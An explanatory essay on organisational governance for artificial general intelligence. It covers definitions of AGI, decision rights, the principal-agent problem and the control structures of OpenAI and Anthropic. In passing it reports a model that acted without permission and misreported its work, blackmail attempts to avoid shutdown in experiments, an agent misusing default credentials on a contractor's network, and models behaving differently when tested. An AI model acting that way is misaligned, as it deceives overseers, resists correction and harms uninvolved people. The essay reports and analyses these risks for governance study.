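# Organisational governance for artificial general intelligence

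## What organisational governance is, and what changes when the AI is general

Organisational governance is the set of rules, roles and procedures an organisation uses to make decisions, check them and answer for them. In a company, it includes the board, shareholder votes and routine rules such as who may sign a contract above a certain sum. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Governance for AGI is the attempt to arrange authority, procedures and accountability so that AGI and systems approaching it do not harm the people and organisations around them.

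Two kinds of organisation face this task. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable ("frontier") models. Deployers, such as banks, hospitals and ministries, use AI systems in their own work and usually buy them from someone else. A developer that uses its own model to write its software is also a deployer.

### Decision rights and the three kinds of mechanism

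Most of the vocabulary comes from the governance of information technology (IT). *Defining organizational AI governance* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) draws on Weill and Ross's definition of IT governance as settling who holds the decision rights and who is accountable, so that people use the technology well. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision. A risk officer who may only advise has no decision right, however senior the post.

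*Artificial Intelligence Governance For Businesses* (Schneider, Abraham and colleagues, 2022) sorts AI governance mechanisms into structural, procedural and relational ones. A bank that wants a model to score loan applications needs all three. Structural mechanisms assign roles and decision rights. At the bank, only the credit committee may approve the model, and a named manager is responsible for it afterwards. Procedural mechanisms are rules and controls. Before approval, analysts run the model on several years of past loans, compare its error rates between groups of applicants and record the results. They repeat the test every quarter, because the people who apply for loans change and a model trained on last year's applicants gradually becomes less accurate. Relational mechanisms get people to talk to one another and to learn. Loan officers take a course on what they can learn from the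 score, and they meet the modelling team each month so that someone who can fix the model hears about any unusual run of refusals.

Definitions of organisational AI governance differ on its purpose. Schneider and colleagues define AI governance for business as the rules, practices and processes that keep a firm's AI in line with its strategies and objectives, including profitability. Mäntymäki and colleagues objected that this leaves out law and ethics, so their definition also covers legal requirements and the organisation's ethical principles. Even under this wider definition, the organisation chooses those principles itself. That is tolerable for a bank's loan model, because the applicants are known and lending law gives them some protection. It is less tolerable for a system whose actions can affect people who never dealt with the bank.

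### What counts as general

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines AGI as AI systems that reach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It acknowledges that this definition is vague and that no definition is generally accepted. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) take a more measurable approach. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), they divide general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people.

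These definitions differ in substance. OpenAI's requires autonomy and ties success to paid work, whereas a system could pass psychological tests in all ten domains without ever having done paid work. Researchers also disagree about whether generality is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. Morris and colleagues (2023) divided systems into narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rejected that split in favour of five levels, which rise with the breadth of tasks a system has mastered.

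People also disagree about how capable a general system must be to count as AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats capability as separate from generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that reasoning, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to those early models. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of the field, thinks that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, and that present systems do not qualify. "Human-level" is not a fixed standard because, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out, people differ widely in ability, schooling and the tools available to them.

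Better evidence will probably not end the argument over what counts as AGI. In 2023, researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that the two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted. Without a shared rule, each organisation can propose the threshold that suits it. On 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia then announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition or a test.

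Substantial payments can also depend on an AGI threshold. According to *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, from the personal newsletter Tech Trenches, the deal in force until April 2026 would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft once OpenAI was judged, under the contract's terms, to have reached AGI. Under the amended deal, the payments continue through 2030 regardless of technological progress. A weakness of any rule that takes effect at "AGI" is that it gives power to whoever decides when AGI has been reached.

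An organisation that waits for agreement on what counts as AGI before arranging its governance will wait too long. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that in tests the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission and did not always report properly what it had done. People could ask who had the power to stop the release, and on what evidence, without settling whether the model was AGI. Schuett and colleagues similarly noted that most of the 50 safety practices they put to experts are relevant to any organisation that builds or uses increasingly general systems, whatever its stated goal.

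Early in 2026, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cited AI systems doing software tasks on their own that take experts nearly five hours. By 10 September, AGI Society was listing OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. The ARC Prize foundation independently tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. With scores like these, a manager can delegate real work to the model, but somebody still has to check the results.

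### The assumptions that a general agent strains

Mäntymäki and colleagues place AI governance within IT governance because they regard AI systems as IT systems with particular capabilities. This works well for the loan model because five conditions hold that nobody needs to state: the system has a fixed purpose, its outputs fall within a known range, a human acts on them, they can be checked as fast as they are produced, and the system is a tool with no aims that could conflict with its user's. Suppose the bank now replaces the model with an AI agent, and a manager tells it to clear the backlog of applications. An agent pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as email, a browser and the payments system.

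The credit committee approved the loan model for one use. A general agent will also draft a contract, rewrite a database or negotiate with a supplier if somebody asks, so if the committee approves "the system", nobody can tell which uses the bank has approved. Users give the agent a new purpose with each instruction, and usually leave much of it unspecified. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. The user has not specified the platform, the customers or the permissible ways of selling to them, so the agent has to decide these itself.

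Testing gets harder for the same reason. The loan model returns a score, and analysts can test it on every loan in the archive, but no archive covers everything that an agent might write, buy or delete. Schneider and colleagues warn that ordinary machine-learning models malfunction in ways that are hard to foresee, so even their range is not fully known.

With the loan model, an officer reads the score and signs the letter, whereas the agent sends the letter itself. Along the way it makes many decisions that no person thinks of, reviews or ratifies. Arbel and colleagues observe that people delegate precisely to avoid making those decisions. A bank that has built its controls around the officer's signature therefore has to put them elsewhere in the process.

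Speed also makes oversight harder, because an officer who can read forty files a day cannot check all the work of an agent that closes thousands. Sampling helps when errors are frequent and of similar size, as a loan model's tend to be, but much less when the main concern is a single disastrous payment. Kolt also describes a circular problem, taken from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in which the organisation adopts the system because it outperforms the staff and then relies on the staff to judge its performance. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), how many agents one person can reliably oversee still has to be established.

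The assumption about aims is the most contested of the five. One can doubt it without believing that software wants anything. Training and instructions give a system tendencies towards certain results, and those tendencies can differ from what its user meant. Arbel and colleagues note that no human fully controls or observes the sources of these tendencies (pretraining, reinforcement learning, system prompts, user prompts and accumulated memories). They also cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Because the experimenters created the conditions that led to this behaviour, the results do not show how often anything similar would happen in a bank. But auditors who regard the system as a tool will test its accuracy and will not think to test whether it behaves differently when it is being tested.

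Not all of this comes from generality. A share-trading algorithm acts without a person's approval and too fast for anyone to check, but its task is narrow enough for a firm to contain it with hard limits on what and how much it may trade. A chatbot without tools has an open-ended purpose and outputs, but a person still decides whether to act on what it produces. A general agent is not confined to a narrow task and can act without waiting for a person, so the firm loses both safeguards.

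### Four routes to harm

These strains turn into harm in four main ways, and different people get hurt in each.

1. The system acts beyond its authority. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who lets an agent improve a slow internet connection. Three months later the FBI is at the door, because somewhere in a chain of agents one had entered default credentials and used a defence contractor's network. The user and the contractor both suffer, and neither had agreed to anything of the sort. Real cases followed in 2026: The Hornet, a newsletter for business leaders, wrote in September of the summer's containment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

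2. Insiders misuse it. Here the system does exactly as it is told, by someone who should not be giving the order. A loan manager has the agent approve his relatives, or an executive at a developer turns an unreleased model on the firm's critics. A large fraud used to need accomplices, any of whom might refuse or talk; an obedient agent can take their place. Owners, colleagues and customers bear the loss, and with a powerful enough model so does the public.

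3. The product harms outsiders while it does its job. Kolt's example is an agent that runs an online business and, in pursuit of profit, discriminates unfairly on price or buys goods that do grave environmental damage. The victims are customers, and also people with no contract with the firm and no voice in its governance. A developer has to reckon as well with the targets of any customer who uses its product for fraud or cyberattacks.

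4. People stop checking because the system does the work. Approval becomes a reflex, and after a year or two the staff can no longer do the task well enough to judge it. The applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses is hurt, as is the employee who signed, and the bank finds that it cannot take the work back. Kolt sees a similar danger in setting AI agents to monitor other AI agents: if the arrangement increases trust and reliance, a failure does more damage.

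Remedies for one of these problems can worsen another. Training an agent to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to act without authorisation but easier to misuse. Reliance conceals the other problems, because people usually discover overreach or fraud by checking, and they check less when they rely on an agent.

### The AI agent as an employee, and where the likeness ends

Economists have a name for the difficulty of delegating to someone whose interests or information differ from one's own: the principal–agent problem. The principal hands over a task and some authority, and the agent carries it out. Jensen and Meckling (1976), whose account *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI, broke the cost of this into parts:

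agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching the agent. Bonding is what the agent spends to bind itself, for instance by posting a guarantee. Residual loss is the value still lost because the agent makes different decisions than the principal would have made. The parts trade off against one another. If the bank lets its AI agent pay out small loans without review, it saves on monitoring but accepts more bad loans.

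Much of the comparison with an employee holds up. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) treats managing staff and managing algorithms as the same problem of keeping semi-autonomous agents to the organisation's objectives. The common law of agency, which Kolt discusses alongside the economics, offers sensible rules for both. An agent must tell the principal the material facts, interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification, and may appoint a sub-agent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency.

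An employer's usual incentives don't work on an AI agent. A bonus works because the employee wants money, and an AI agent doesn't want money unless somebody builds that in. Fines, prison and a bad reputation fail for the same reason. Often the problem is competence anyway, and no reward will give an agent the skill to handle a case unlike anything in its training. Designers could give the agent a stake in its own resources, but Matthew Oliver, a philosopher whom Kolt quotes, replies that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. A system that valued its own freedom would also have an incentive to resist being switched off.

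An employee is also one person whom colleagues can find and question, whereas AI agents copy, split and merge. In the householder's story, the small agents that had probed the router no longer existed by the time anyone asked about them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) stresses that even a single agent can change after it has been delegated a task. Its principal knows it only through the traces it leaves. The agent that the committee approved in March may behave differently in June, after an update and three months of accumulated memory.

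In some ways, an AI agent is easier to oversee than a human employee. Developers can make an agent log everything it does. They can also read the intermediate steps of its reasoning, although these may not accurately reflect how it reached a decision, and run experiments on it that they could not run on a person.

Kolt disagrees with Arbel and colleagues about whether legal incentives could ever work on AI agents themselves. Arbel and colleagues think they could. A sanction that takes away the resources an agent needs for its goal should deter a competent agent, whatever its inner life, provided that the sanction reaches the right agent. To ensure that it does, they propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI systems would run, with its own money and computing power to lose. Oliver's objection applies to this scheme with some force, because it gives AI systems assets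 to guard. The scheme also relies on badly run algorithmic corporations failing over time, and somebody would have to bear the damage they did before they failed.

An organisation that must decide now is left with the remedies named in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*: human review of what the agent does, and built-in limits on what it can do. Pay, reputation and legal liability still influence the managers who set the agent's permissions and the directors who employ them.

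## Why governance research has said little about general AI

Research on organisational governance offers firms little guidance on how to review and limit a general agent. Schneider and colleagues built their framework for businesses around AI systems that learn from samples of data. It covers the governance of the data, the models trained on them and the systems built around the models. They mention AGI in passing, for instance when they note that nobody knows when general intelligence could emerge, and discuss it in a single paragraph on future work.

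### One paragraph about AGI

In that paragraph, Schneider and colleagues expect AGI to be more autonomous than present systems and to pursue goals that people have specified in advance. It would collect its own data and learn from them, as AlphaGo did with the board game Go. Someone would therefore have to specify the goals correctly and restrict how the system may reach them, for example by forbidding it to deceive or endanger people. Schneider and colleagues hope the rest of the framework will last, perhaps with goals and constraints added to the list of things a firm governs.

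The proposal identifies real dangers but makes nobody responsible for dealing with them. It doesn't specify who writes the goals, who checks that the system stays within its limits, or what happens when it doesn't. A ban on deception depends on tests that can detect it and on somebody who can act on the results. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra needed both. The proposal also doesn't distinguish between developers and deployers. A bank that buys an agent can write its instructions, but the developer has already shaped much of its behaviour in training.

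Elsewhere in the same article, Schneider and colleagues suggest some of the missing pieces: an AI risk manager who could veto the rollout of a system, separate roles for the people who build models and those who test them, and a "big red emergency button" to disable the AI. They propose these for ordinary machine learning and never connect them with AGI.

They also say little about reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying things and receiving a score, because businesses were getting most of their benefit from models trained on labelled examples. Yet they expect AGI to learn this way, so their framework has the least detail on the kind of learning they expect it will need to govern. Their forecast was half right, since today's general-purpose models first learn from vast collections of existing text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the models' behaviour.

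### What the reviews searched for and found

More than one framework has this omission. Mäntymäki and colleagues, whose opinion paper placed AI governance within IT governance, called for a synthesis of the scattered literature. Their group at the University of Turku has since produced two. Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues published a systematic review, *AI governance*, in 2023. Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues (2026) then compared academic studies with "grey literature" (documents from standards bodies, consultancies, think tanks and AI companies) in *Implementing AI Governance*. *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies* (Schneider, Abraham and Meske, 2024, with updates into 2026) adapts the earlier business framework to systems such as ChatGPT.

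| Work | What the researchers searched | What they kept | Where AGI appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, business framework | Articles from 2011 to May 2021; 1,627 hits | 30 articles, plus a freer search to fill gaps | Passing remarks and a paragraph on future work |
| Mäntymäki and colleagues | No systematic search | None | Nowhere |
| Birkstedt and colleagues | Articles from 2010 to 2021; 1,071 hits | 68 articles | Nowhere |
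| Khan and colleagues | January 2022 to March 2025; 1,501 academic studies and 292 practitioner documents | 48 studies and 27 documents | In the title of one cited work |
| Schneider and colleagues, generative AI | After 2021, up to August 2026; 2,000 results examined | 58 articles, plus a freer search | Not among the things it tells a firm to govern |

Two groups chose the questions and categories for all five works in the table, so the works provide less confirmation than five independent studies would. Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and Birkstedt co-wrote the three Turku works, and Schneider, Abraham and Meske co-wrote the other two. Both groups searched widely, however, and neither found a body of work on AGI in organisations that it thought deserved its own heading.

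Of the 68 articles that Birkstedt and colleagues reviewed, 61 were conceptual and only three were empirical. Researchers had listed the issues (bias, opacity, unclear responsibility) but knew little about how organisations put governance into practice or whether ethical principles changed anything. Birkstedt and colleagues recommend that each organisation set up an oversight unit for AI, comparable to the data protection officer that European law requires.

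Birkstedt and colleagues did include work on more advanced systems in their sample. Perry and Uuk (2019), for instance, define AI governance as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. Maas (2018) wrote about regulating for "normal AI accidents", and Liu and Maas (2021) about long-term strategies. Birkstedt and colleagues placed Maas's articles under technology, among problems such as discrimination and human control, and Perry and Uuk's under the translation of policy into practice. Those headings suited their question, but a reader who knows the field only through the review would not learn that anyone had asked what changes when systems become much more capable.

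Khan and colleagues found that academics tend to start from principles such as privacy and to focus on steps taken before a system goes into use, including bias testing and approval. Practitioners write more about policies, access controls and monitoring once the system is in use. The comparison covers the governance of data, algorithms and models, but not of an agent's actions.

The only work with AGI in its title is the 2023 expert survey by Schuett and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. Khan and colleagues take two practices from it, regular model updates and the tracking of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and list both under data. They describe weight tracking as a way to monitor a model's behaviour. In the survey, it meant keeping account of every copy of a powerful model, which mainly guards against theft. Khan and colleagues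 thus treat a practice devised for AGI developers as routine maintenance, listing it alongside Perplexity's daily database backups.

Schneider and colleagues come closer to discussing general AI in their work on generative AI. They observe that more autonomous systems need closer monitoring, that models develop some abilities as they grow that nobody trained them to have, and that every employee may end up supervising an AI assistant. They also cite a survey of more than 100 chief executives, over a third of whom said that AI could destroy humanity within a decade. They discuss the survey and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings as influences on how people feel about AI. A firm could also treat the survey as a reason to examine what its own systems might do.

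### Testing the explanations

Early researchers may have written little about AGI because it seemed too far off, but this explains the later work poorly. The searches for the business framework and the Turku review covered nothing published after 2021, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. However, Khan and colleagues read material published up to March 2025, and the generative-AI review runs to August 2026, when firms had been buying general-purpose models for years.

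Another possible reason is that researchers inherited their categories. Schneider and colleagues took the outline of their business framework from existing frameworks for IT and data governance. Such frameworks divide technology into things an organisation owns, which makes a general agent easy to overlook because what matters about it is what it does. But Birkstedt and colleagues deliberately avoided starting from IT governance models and added "ethics" to their search terms. To their surprise, IT governance was largely absent from the articles they found, and AGI was absent too. The influence of IT governance therefore explains how the frameworks are organised better than it explains why the research says little about AGI.

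Limited access to developers is probably another reason. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and Birkstedt and colleagues report that expertise and power are concentrated in them. Most of the lead authors in their sample worked at universities, with 57 university affiliations and six company ones. Mäntymäki and colleagues deliberately chose not to focus on the largest companies, which is sensible if the aim is to help many firms. Cihon and colleagues (2021) had already studied how large corporations such as Alphabet and Amazon could govern AI in the public interest, and Mäntymäki and colleagues wanted a definition that would also suit smaller organisations that only use AI.

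But the same researchers had hardly studied ordinary banks and hospitals either, as the three empirical articles show, though these are much less closed than AI developers. Schneider and colleagues complain that work on governing generative AI has mostly taken the viewpoint of model providers, policymakers and society, or dealt with single aspects such as trust. Developers' secrecy may explain why outsiders know so little about how they reach decisions, but it doesn't explain why frameworks for deployers leave out general agents.

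The most convincing explanation is that the reviews excluded the kinds of documents that make up much of the writing on AGI. Most of the articles that Schneider and colleagues rejected for the generative-AI review discussed generative AI and governance but were not about companies, even when they contained words such as "business" or "organization". Khan and colleagues excluded preprints, practitioner documents with a purely technical or legal focus, and organisations with a niche focus.

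The articles that Birkstedt and colleagues kept support the same explanation. Some propose an intergovernmental AI organisation, and Aliman and Kester (2019) treat AI governance as a matter of building systems that share human values. Researchers who study states, ethics or the design of AI systems had taken up the questions about very capable AI, and few of them were asking what a company's board or risk officer should do. This is an inference, because neither group reports how many of the discarded items concerned AGI.

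### Whether AGI needs separate treatment

One can also reply that nothing is missing, because AGI needs no separate governance. Mäntymäki and colleagues do not make this argument, but their views support it. They want governance to avoid duplicate processes, and they think IT governance may eventually absorb AI governance altogether.

A stronger argument is that organisations need no separate rules for AGI, because they are responsible for whatever is done in their name, whether by a person or a machine. A bank needs a limit on payments whether a clerk, a script or a general agent sends the money, and the limit works without anyone deciding how intelligent the sender is. Separate rules for AGI would depend on its disputed definition, and a firm could escape them by calling its system something else. They would also draw attention away from unfair loan decisions happening now, towards harms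 that may never happen.

Much of this argument is right, and it is a good reason to attach rules to actions and permissions instead of to the label "AGI". But the argument fails where a control depends on the kind of actor it controls. A payment limit works regardless of who or what sends the payment, but the credit committee's approval and the loan officer's signature become much less effective when a general agent replaces the loan model. Mäntymäki and colleagues themselves say that AI needs distinct tools for now, because it learns and changes.

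Developers also face decisions for which ordinary IT governance has no procedure. Unlike a bank installing new accounting software, a developer has to ask whether its next, larger model will acquire unforeseen abilities, and may have to decide whether to continue training before it knows the answer.

An organisation can settle the disagreement by checking whether each existing control would still work if the actor were fast, versatile and free to choose its own steps. Controls that would still work can stay as they are.

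### What came from outside the field

Safety research, which studies how people, equipment and procedures fail together, offered some help. The idea behind Maas's title is the "normal accident", which a complex, tightly connected system will produce sooner or later even though no single part fails badly. On this view, thorough testing of an agent is not enough, because the agent also has to work safely with the staff who watch it and the software it can reach. Birkstedt and colleagues report that Shneiderman (2020) treats safety culture, the shared habits with which staff handle hazards, as a vital part of an organisation's norms. Their review included these ideas only as single entries and did not change its four themes to reflect them.

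The most direct contribution was the 2023 survey, in which Schuett and colleagues approached 92 experts from AGI developers, universities and civil society and received 51 replies. Respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI developers should do, and on average they agreed with every one. For each of five practices, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly: assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, having third parties audit models, restricting how customers may use them, and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Respondents who worked for AGI developers agreed more, on average, than the others.

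The survey was a real advance on a literature that had no list of practices, and the support from inside the companies is notable. But it is limited as evidence, because the researchers chose whom to invite, nearly half of those invited did not answer, and people already worried about AGI were probably the most likely to take part. Agreeing with a practice also did not commit respondents to it. Someone can favour third-party audits in principle and still oppose one that would delay a launch by three months. Above all, the survey measured opinion about what developers should do, not whether any of the practices prevents harm.

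Developers have since adopted some of them, at least on paper. The practitioner documents that Khan and colleagues collected include OpenAI's 2023 commitments, cited for guardrails against crossing red lines, and Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, cited for its forecasts of model performance. They also include a 2025 report in which Google describes safety tuning and model cards (short public accounts of what a model is for and how it performed in tests). These are all the companies' own accounts. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that testing before release has become established practice, because the company gave up a launch over the results. But a single case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a rival were about to release something better.

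## Choosing who controls the organisation

Who can dismiss a company's decision-makers partly determines whether it would hold back a model when a rival is about to release a better one. In most companies, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive. A chief executive who delays a profitable product has to keep the board's confidence, and directors who support the delay have to keep the shareholders' confidence. Founders who want an AI developer to put safety ahead of profit have therefore tried to change who elects the directors.

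| Arrangement | Who can replace the directors | Pressure it resists | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders, by majority vote | Managers who enrich themselves at the owners' expense | Shareholders can punish a costly delay |
| Founder control through special shares | Founders, whose shares carry extra votes | Investors who want quicker returns | Nobody can outvote founders who are wrong |
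| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, as in an ordinary company | The claim that directors must put profit first | Shareholders can elect directors who favour profit anyway |
| Non-profit parent | The non-profit's board, which usually picks its own successors | Investors, who have no vote in the non-profit | The company still needs investors' money and its staff's goodwill |
| Independent trust | Trustees, for the seats that the trust fills | Shareholders and managers who want a compliant board | Somebody may be able to amend or end the trust |
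| State or multinational project | Ministers, or several governments together | The need to make sales | Military rivalry, secrecy and changes of government |

Shareholders elect the directors of a public benefit corporation, as they do in an ordinary company, but the directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Directors who want to delay a dangerous product can therefore defend the decision as part of their job, though shareholders who disagree can still vote them out. Whether anyone can force reluctant directors to honour the public benefit depends on legal enforcement.

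Founder control has the opposite weakness, because it protects founders who don't want to be careful as well as those who do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* mentions Meta, which for years resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. Those shareholders could not outvote Mark Zuckerberg, whose special shares give him a majority of the votes. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

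In a state project, ministers have control instead of shareholders. A government can pay for years of research without selling anything, but it may want the result for its armed forces and have good reasons to keep outsiders away. Several governments could share control, as they do at CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote on the governing council. Sharing control makes it harder for one country to take over the project, but it could also slow down an urgent decision, particularly if the members suspected one another of running competing projects at home.

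### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

At OpenAI, the directors of a non-profit controlled the commercial company and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had helped design this structure so that OpenAI could build powerful AI without commercial incentives distorting its choices. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed him, saying it had lost confidence in him.

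The board was entitled to do this, and no shareholder could overrule it. But Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered Altman a job within days, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him. Venture capitalists also pressed for his return. Many employees held equity in the company, which investors had valued at more than $80 billion, and the dismissal seemed likely to destroy much of that value. Five days after removing Altman, the board took him back, and two of the directors who had voted him out resigned.

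The directors' power to dismiss Altman failed because they could not also make researchers stay, stop Microsoft from hiring them or oblige investors to provide more money. If everyone who threatened to leave had done so, the non-profit would have controlled a company with hardly any staff. The directors could have accepted that outcome, since their duty was to the mission and not to the company's value. Once it became clear that they would not, the people threatening to leave had the stronger position.

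Better preparation might have changed the result. The board could have found a successor whom the staff respected, spoken to Microsoft beforehand and set out its evidence against Altman. Instead, it gave employees little to weigh against the likely loss of their savings. But even a well-prepared board would have faced staff whose equity depended on the company's commercial success. It is unclear whether the poor preparation or the staff's financial interest was decisive. The directors may also have been wrong about Altman, in which case the staff corrected a serious mistake.

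Anyone who gives a controller the power to dismiss the chief executive should therefore plan for the week after it is used. Somebody has to run the company, pay for its computing and persuade the main researchers to stay. A controller who cannot do these things can effectively dismiss only a chief executive whom nobody wants to keep.

OpenAI spent much of the next two years changing its structure. In December 2024, it proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit would hold shares but give up control. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, had already sued over OpenAI's turn towards profit. In March 2025, a federal judge in California refused to block the conversion before a trial but did not decide whether it was lawful. Two months later, OpenAI abandoned the plan to end the non-profit's control.

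In October 2025, OpenAI completed a different restructuring. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The foundation also received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. OpenAI dropped its earlier cap on investors' returns.

The foundation can formally do what the board did in 2023. It would face the same difficulties, with more money at stake, and its own wealth would fall with the share price. When the restructuring took effect, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The structure may also not last. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general who had agreed to the restructuring to change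 its terms should they make it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price.

### Anthropic's two special shares

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders once worked at OpenAI. During the 2023 crisis, investors and clients kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. Anthropic has since combined three of the arrangements in the table: it is a public benefit corporation, a trust elects most of its directors, and its founders have special voting rights. In August 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported the plan for the founders' voting rights, which was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

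These arrangements now apply to a listed company. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Of the four other classes that Financial Express lists, only Class N gives its holders a separate claim on profits. Strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which ordinarily carry no vote. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters.

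The other two classes consist of one share each. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus, explains that this is not a fixed number of votes, because the share's weight adjusts to the number of other votes at stake:

Class F votes = (50.1 ÷ 49.9) × all other votes

If the other shareholders have 1,000 votes between them, the Class F share has about 1,004. If Anthropic then issues enough new shares to raise the other shareholders' total to 2,000 votes, the Class F share has about 2,008. The founders therefore keep their majority no matter how many shares Anthropic sells to the public.

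Founder LLC owns the Class F share. Its members are the seven founders: the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, who is the company's president; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei therefore needs three of the others to agree with him. The Straits Times contrasts this with SpaceX, which concentrated power in Musk alone when it listed its shares. But the seven have worked together for years, so they may not check one another as much as strangers would.

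Some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A votes, provided that enough founders or shareholders take part to meet the quorum rules. Suppose three founders support a resolution, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes are in favour, 60% of the Class F votes count in favour, and the resolution passes. Public shareholders therefore have real influence only when the founders disagree. Founders may also vote their own Class A shares as they like.

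The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns the only Class T share, which gives it the power to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the outside lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, describes a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gain the power to elect a board majority over time. The trust is now intended to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist.

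With 50.1% of the shareholder vote, the founders decide the outcome when shareholders vote, and they normally choose three of the directors. The directors in the trust's four seats can outvote those three when the board votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) observes that it would be a mistake to add the founders' 50.1% and the trust's seats together as if they were shares of one vote.

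If the founders want to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous, the trustees cannot forbid it, because the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise against the release, and the four directors they elected can vote against it. If those directors refuse, the trustees can replace them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, and electing and replacing directors is the clearest way it could do so.

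The same applies to dismissing Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that the trust cannot do this directly, so the trustees would need directors who were willing to do it. Because this takes time, it would work for a dispute that lasted months, but it might not stop a release planned for the next morning, which the trustees might not even have heard about.

The trust's majority also depends on the trustees filling their seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board on 7 October, before the listing. The trustees had not filled one of the trust's four seats since Jay Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split along those lines over a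 release, he would have made the decision.

Founder control can end, although probably not soon. Founders can lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed from their position for "cause". If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The trust's authority would matter most after the founders had gone, because it would still elect most of the directors if the Class T share remained in place. Class A shareholders would control the other seats and the general votes.

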